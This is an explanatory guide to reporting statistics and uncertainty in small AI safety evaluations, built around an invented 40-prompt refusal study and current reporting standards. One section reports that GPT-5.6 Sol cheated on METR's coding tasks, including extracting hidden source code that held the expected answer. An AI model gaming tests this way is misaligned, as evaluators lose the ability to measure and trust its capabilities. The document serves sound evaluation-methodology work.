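Arawjo cites an earlier review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, correct or not. The review covered benchmark papers in general, so the share among small safety studies may differ. Some researchers calculate uncertainty but don't publish it. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reprints a comment by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who says the company measures error bars internally. He attributes their absence from published results to bad convention, laziness and the wish to write for a worldwide audience.

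### The same study, reported well

Before rewriting the paper, two members of the team label all 80 answers by hand. The results section then reads:

> We fine-tuned a 7B model once, with training seed 42. The original and fine-tuned models each answered the same 40 harmful requests once, at temperature 0.7. The original complied with 12 of 40 (30%, 95% Wilson interval 18% to 45%) and the fine-tuned model with 6 of 40 (15%, 7% to 29%). Eight requests changed from compliance to refusal and two changed the other way, so compliance fell by 15 percentage points (95% Tango interval from a 1-point rise to a 31-point fall; exact McNemar p = 0.11). These intervals reflect the choice of requests and randomness in the answers, but not differences between training runs. We wrote the requests before training, one on each of 40 subjects, as direct single messages in English. A language model graded the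 answers. Two of us then labelled all 80 without knowing which model had produced them. We disagreed on 3 and settled those by discussion. Our final labels matched the grader's. The result applies to this one fine-tuned model and to requests of this kind. Forty requests are too few to establish whether the fine-tuned model complies less often than the original.

Reporting the counts behind a percentage lets a reader check its precision. 15% alone could mean 3 of 20, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 36%, or 75 of 500, with an interval of 12% to 18%.

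A reader can repeat the paired test from the numbers of changed requests, 8 and 2, but not from the totals alone, because the same compliance rates of 30% and 15% can give different p-values. If the fine-tuned model had complied only with requests that the original also complied with, the changes would be 6 and 0 and the p-value 0.03. If the two models had complied with entirely different requests, the changes would be 12 and 6 and the p-value 0.24.

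Because the team reports a single training run, readers know to allow for variation between seeds themselves. A reader who suspects that compliance rates have a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds can combine this with the paired standard error of 7.5 points to get about 9.6 points.

The team's account of how it chose the requests lets readers look for overlap with the training examples and for signs that the team later dropped awkward requests. The 3 disagreements give an idea of how many answers were borderline, and 3 is large compared with a net change of 6.

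Describing the population shows readers whether the interval applies to these 40 requests or to others like them. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to select studies for literature reviews, likewise recommends that authors who report intervals state clearly which population the intervals apply to.

### A table to fill in

Even "sample size" can be ambiguous. Sanders gives the example of a test with 150 science questions on 3 topics, ten answers per question and one trained model. Depending on the claim, the sample size could be 3 topics, 150 questions, 1,500 answers or 1 model, and a team filling in a reporting table has to choose which to report.

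| What to report | Entry for the 40-prompt study |
|---|---|
| Claim and population | This fine-tuned model, on direct harmful requests in English |
| Numerator and denominator | Original 12/40, fine-tuned 6/40 |
| Items excluded, and why | None |
| Unit of analysis | One request; each has its own subject, so no grouping |
| Training runs and answers | One fine-tuning run; one answer per request from each model |
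| What the error bar measures (items, seeds or answers) | Items and answers together; not seeds |
| How the team computed it | Wilson for each rate, Tango for the difference |
| Paired result | 8 changed to refusal, 2 to compliance; exact McNemar p = 0.11 |
| Grader and checks | Language model, then two people on all 80 answers; 3 initial disagreements |
| Runs discarded | None |
| Choices made after seeing results | Hand labelling, which changed no verdicts |
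| Environment record | Lockfile, container digest, weights hash, hardware, settings and full inputs, all in the repository |

Choices made after seeing results are hard to reconstruct from memory, so the team should log them as it works. If there were none, it helps to write "None", because a blank could also mean that nobody kept track. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who revise a prompt or grading rule to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

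### Releasing the answers

A score on 40 prompts moves in steps of 2.5 points, so writing 15.00% instead of 15% adds no information. A file with the verdict on every prompt is much more useful, because other researchers can use it to calculate a different interval or check whether the compliances cluster on one subject. They can also give a third model the same prompts and compare it with both of the team's models item by item. If the file includes the models' answers, they can apply a stricter grading rule without running any model.

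Summary files are a poor substitute for the results for individual entries. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, acknowledges that its released result files leave out the overall confidence intervals, so a reader would have to recompute them from the individual results. Fourteen of the summary files also record complete coverage even though they list entries on which the tool was uncertain, an error that nobody could correct from the summaries alone.

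One row per answer is enough. Each row should include the prompt's identifier and subject, the model, both seeds, the full answer, every grader's label, the final label and the reason for any exclusion.

For the invented study, that makes 80 rows. The 62 refusals are usually safe to publish. The 18 compliant answers may contain instructions that would help someone cause harm, and the team has several options for them:

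- Publish every verdict, but replace a dangerous answer with a one-line description and a hash of the text. Anyone who later gets access can then confirm that the team hasn't altered it.
- Share the full answers with researchers who accept conditions. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gives usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as examples of safeguards for risky releases.
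- For the most dangerous material, let an outside body check it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommend giving the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report.

Another drawback of publishing the prompts is that developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. But then outsiders can't test another model on the same items, so a team that withholds its prompts should at least share them on request.

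### What current standards ask for

The main standards don't quite fit a small refusal study. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for companies that report dangerous-capability tests. NIST is drafting a broader set of voluntary practices, AI 800-2. It announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The international guidance, published in July, still linked to that draft, and it excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results from its scope.

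Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several practices from the draft and shows much of its detail.

| | Uncertainty | Item-level results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Error bars, intervals or tests, at least for the main claims | Access to data and code, but authors may answer "No" with a reason | The conference rejects papers without the checklist |
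| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Statistical analysis that recognizes variation from both answer sampling and test items | "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" | Voluntary |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | An interval or standard error; for full credit, also the number of runs | One example item and response | Voluntary; outsiders can use it to score a report |

The conference's checklist is the most precise about what an error bar means: "The factors of variability that the error bars are capturing should be clearly stated." Authors also have to explain how they calculated the bars and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. According to the guidelines, authors should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values such as negative error rates. The usual interval for 1 compliance in 40 extends below zero in this way. Under a separate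 item, authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs.

STREAM has no such requirement about the source of variation. Its model example gives a score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten full runs of a benchmark. A reader can't tell whether the interval reflects differences between runs, the choice of questions or both. STREAM is stronger than the NeurIPS checklist on automated graders. A company that uses one must state whether it compared the grader with people or another grader, and for full credit must normally report how well they agreed. The NeurIPS checklist has no equivalent item.

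In their comments on AI 800-2, the Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should have to run each task several times. The draft treats the number of trials as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran 14 models five times per task and found that reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They also want evaluators to release transcripts. They had a language model check the transcripts of a customer-service test and found that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show.

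The case for repetition is strongest when the question is about consistency rather than an average compliance rate. A developer can more easily fix a model that always fails on the same five requests than one that fails on a different five each time. A group of civil rights and civil society organizations supported the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

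For the 40-prompt study, I would combine the checklist's rule on error bars, STREAM's questions about graders and NIST's suggestion about item-level results.

### When the result depends on a scoring rule

Some results depend more on the scoring rule than on the variation an interval measures. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

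METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
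| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval for the standard rule excludes both of the other estimates because it reflects only chance variation under that rule, not the effect of choosing a different rule. Discarding the attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR published all three figures, said which rule it normally uses, and wrote that it considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. Reporting only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have left out this context.

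The invented team could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose 3 of the fine-tuned model's refusals and 1 of the original model's go on to give some of the requested steps. If these partial answers count as refusals, compliance falls from 12 to 6 prompts, or 15 percentage points. If they count as compliances, it falls from 13 to 9, or 10 points. The team should choose its main rule before seeing the answers and also report the result under the other rule. If the conclusion depends on the rule, the team should say so in the abstract.

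### Exploratory work, cost and hidden biases

A small study still needs thorough reporting when it is exploratory, though researchers sometimes argue otherwise. Exploratory work is legitimate, and the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines have separate categories for negative results and for highly novel ideas that a single paper can't fully validate. But an exploratory paper needs to word its claims accordingly, for example "we saw fewer compliances in one run and plan to test five more" rather than "halves harmful compliance". It also has more reason to list everything the team tried, because readers need to know how many chances the team had to find something interesting. With very few items, it may be better to show every result and omit the interval. Arawjo's statistics package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

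A lack of time or computing is a better excuse, but it doesn't justify every omission. NeurIPS lets authors answer "No" on error bars if these would take too much computing, which makes sense for variation across training seeds. That exception shouldn't cover the interval on 6 of 40, which takes one line of code and no new runs. Reporting counts, paired results and a verdict file also takes little work, and labelling 80 answers takes an afternoon. A team that can't afford more training runs can still publish if it limits its claim to the model it trained.

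Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects to the conference's rules themselves. He calls statistics a set of arbitrary rules for approval and asks "Who does this help?" about careful error bars on ten reruns. This is a fair complaint about error bars that authors add only to satisfy a checklist, especially when nobody knows what they measure. Yet Recht accepts statistical tests for approving medicines, and safety evaluations can inform similar decisions. METR used its evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the model had reached a risk threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In the 40-prompt study, the interval helps anyone deciding whether to adopt the fine-tuning, because it shows that the data are compatible with no benefit.

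The most serious objection to error bars is that they give false assurance because they leave out systematic error, a bias that every run shares. In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov describes how this nearly misled him. He asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose a poker bet and varied only the opponent's name, with 400 runs per name. One male and one female name gave different results, so he concluded that the model was sexist. When he tried ten names, the bias seemed to depend on the particular name rather than its gender. When he then raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to different names and sometimes changed direction. More runs of the first experiment would have narrowed its error bars without showing that his explanation was wrong.

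The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends repeating an analysis from different starting points, but regards the spread in the results as only an approximate lower bound on one kind of uncertainty.

This objection is correct, but leaving out the interval would only hide one more source of error. The team should describe its interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. It can also vary a few choices that shouldn't matter, such as the system prompt or the wording of the requests, and report how much the score changes. Seryakov estimates that such checks make experiments take ten times as long. If that is too long, he suggests restricting the conclusion to the settings tested, which takes no extra time.

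### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should start with the claim, because the right interval depends on what the authors are claiming.

1. **What does the claim cover?** If the abstract describes a training method but the team trained one model, no number of prompts will fix the mismatch. The authors should narrow the claim or train more models.
2. **How many failures were there, out of how many items?** If the paper gives only percentages, nobody can judge the precision. Ask for counts before considering anything else in the results.
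3. **Where did the items come from?** If the authors used templates, the study probably contains less information than its item count suggests. If they removed items after reading the answers, the score may be biased, and a wider interval won't correct it.
4. **Who checked the grader?** If nobody did, the difference between the models may come from the grader. A high agreement score isn't enough. Arawjo found that the risk of false positives doesn't disappear at high agreement, even for yes-or-no labels.
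5. **What varies within the error bar?** If the bar shows the spread over three seeds on one prompt set, it doesn't support a claim about other prompts. If the authors can't explain what it measures, ignore it.
6. **Did the authors compare the models item by item?** If they didn't, they probably lost precision, and "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was weak.
7. **What else did they run?** If they picked the best of five seeds, the 40-prompt study would look about 5 points safer by luck alone. If they don't know how many runs there were, treat the finding as a hypothesis.
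8. **Would another reasonable scoring rule or prompt format change the conclusion?** If so, the finding holds only under the rule or format the authors chose, and the abstract should name it.
9. **Could someone else regrade the answers and rerun the study?** If not, the finding may still be true, but a group that later gets 11 compliances instead of 6 will have no way to find out why.
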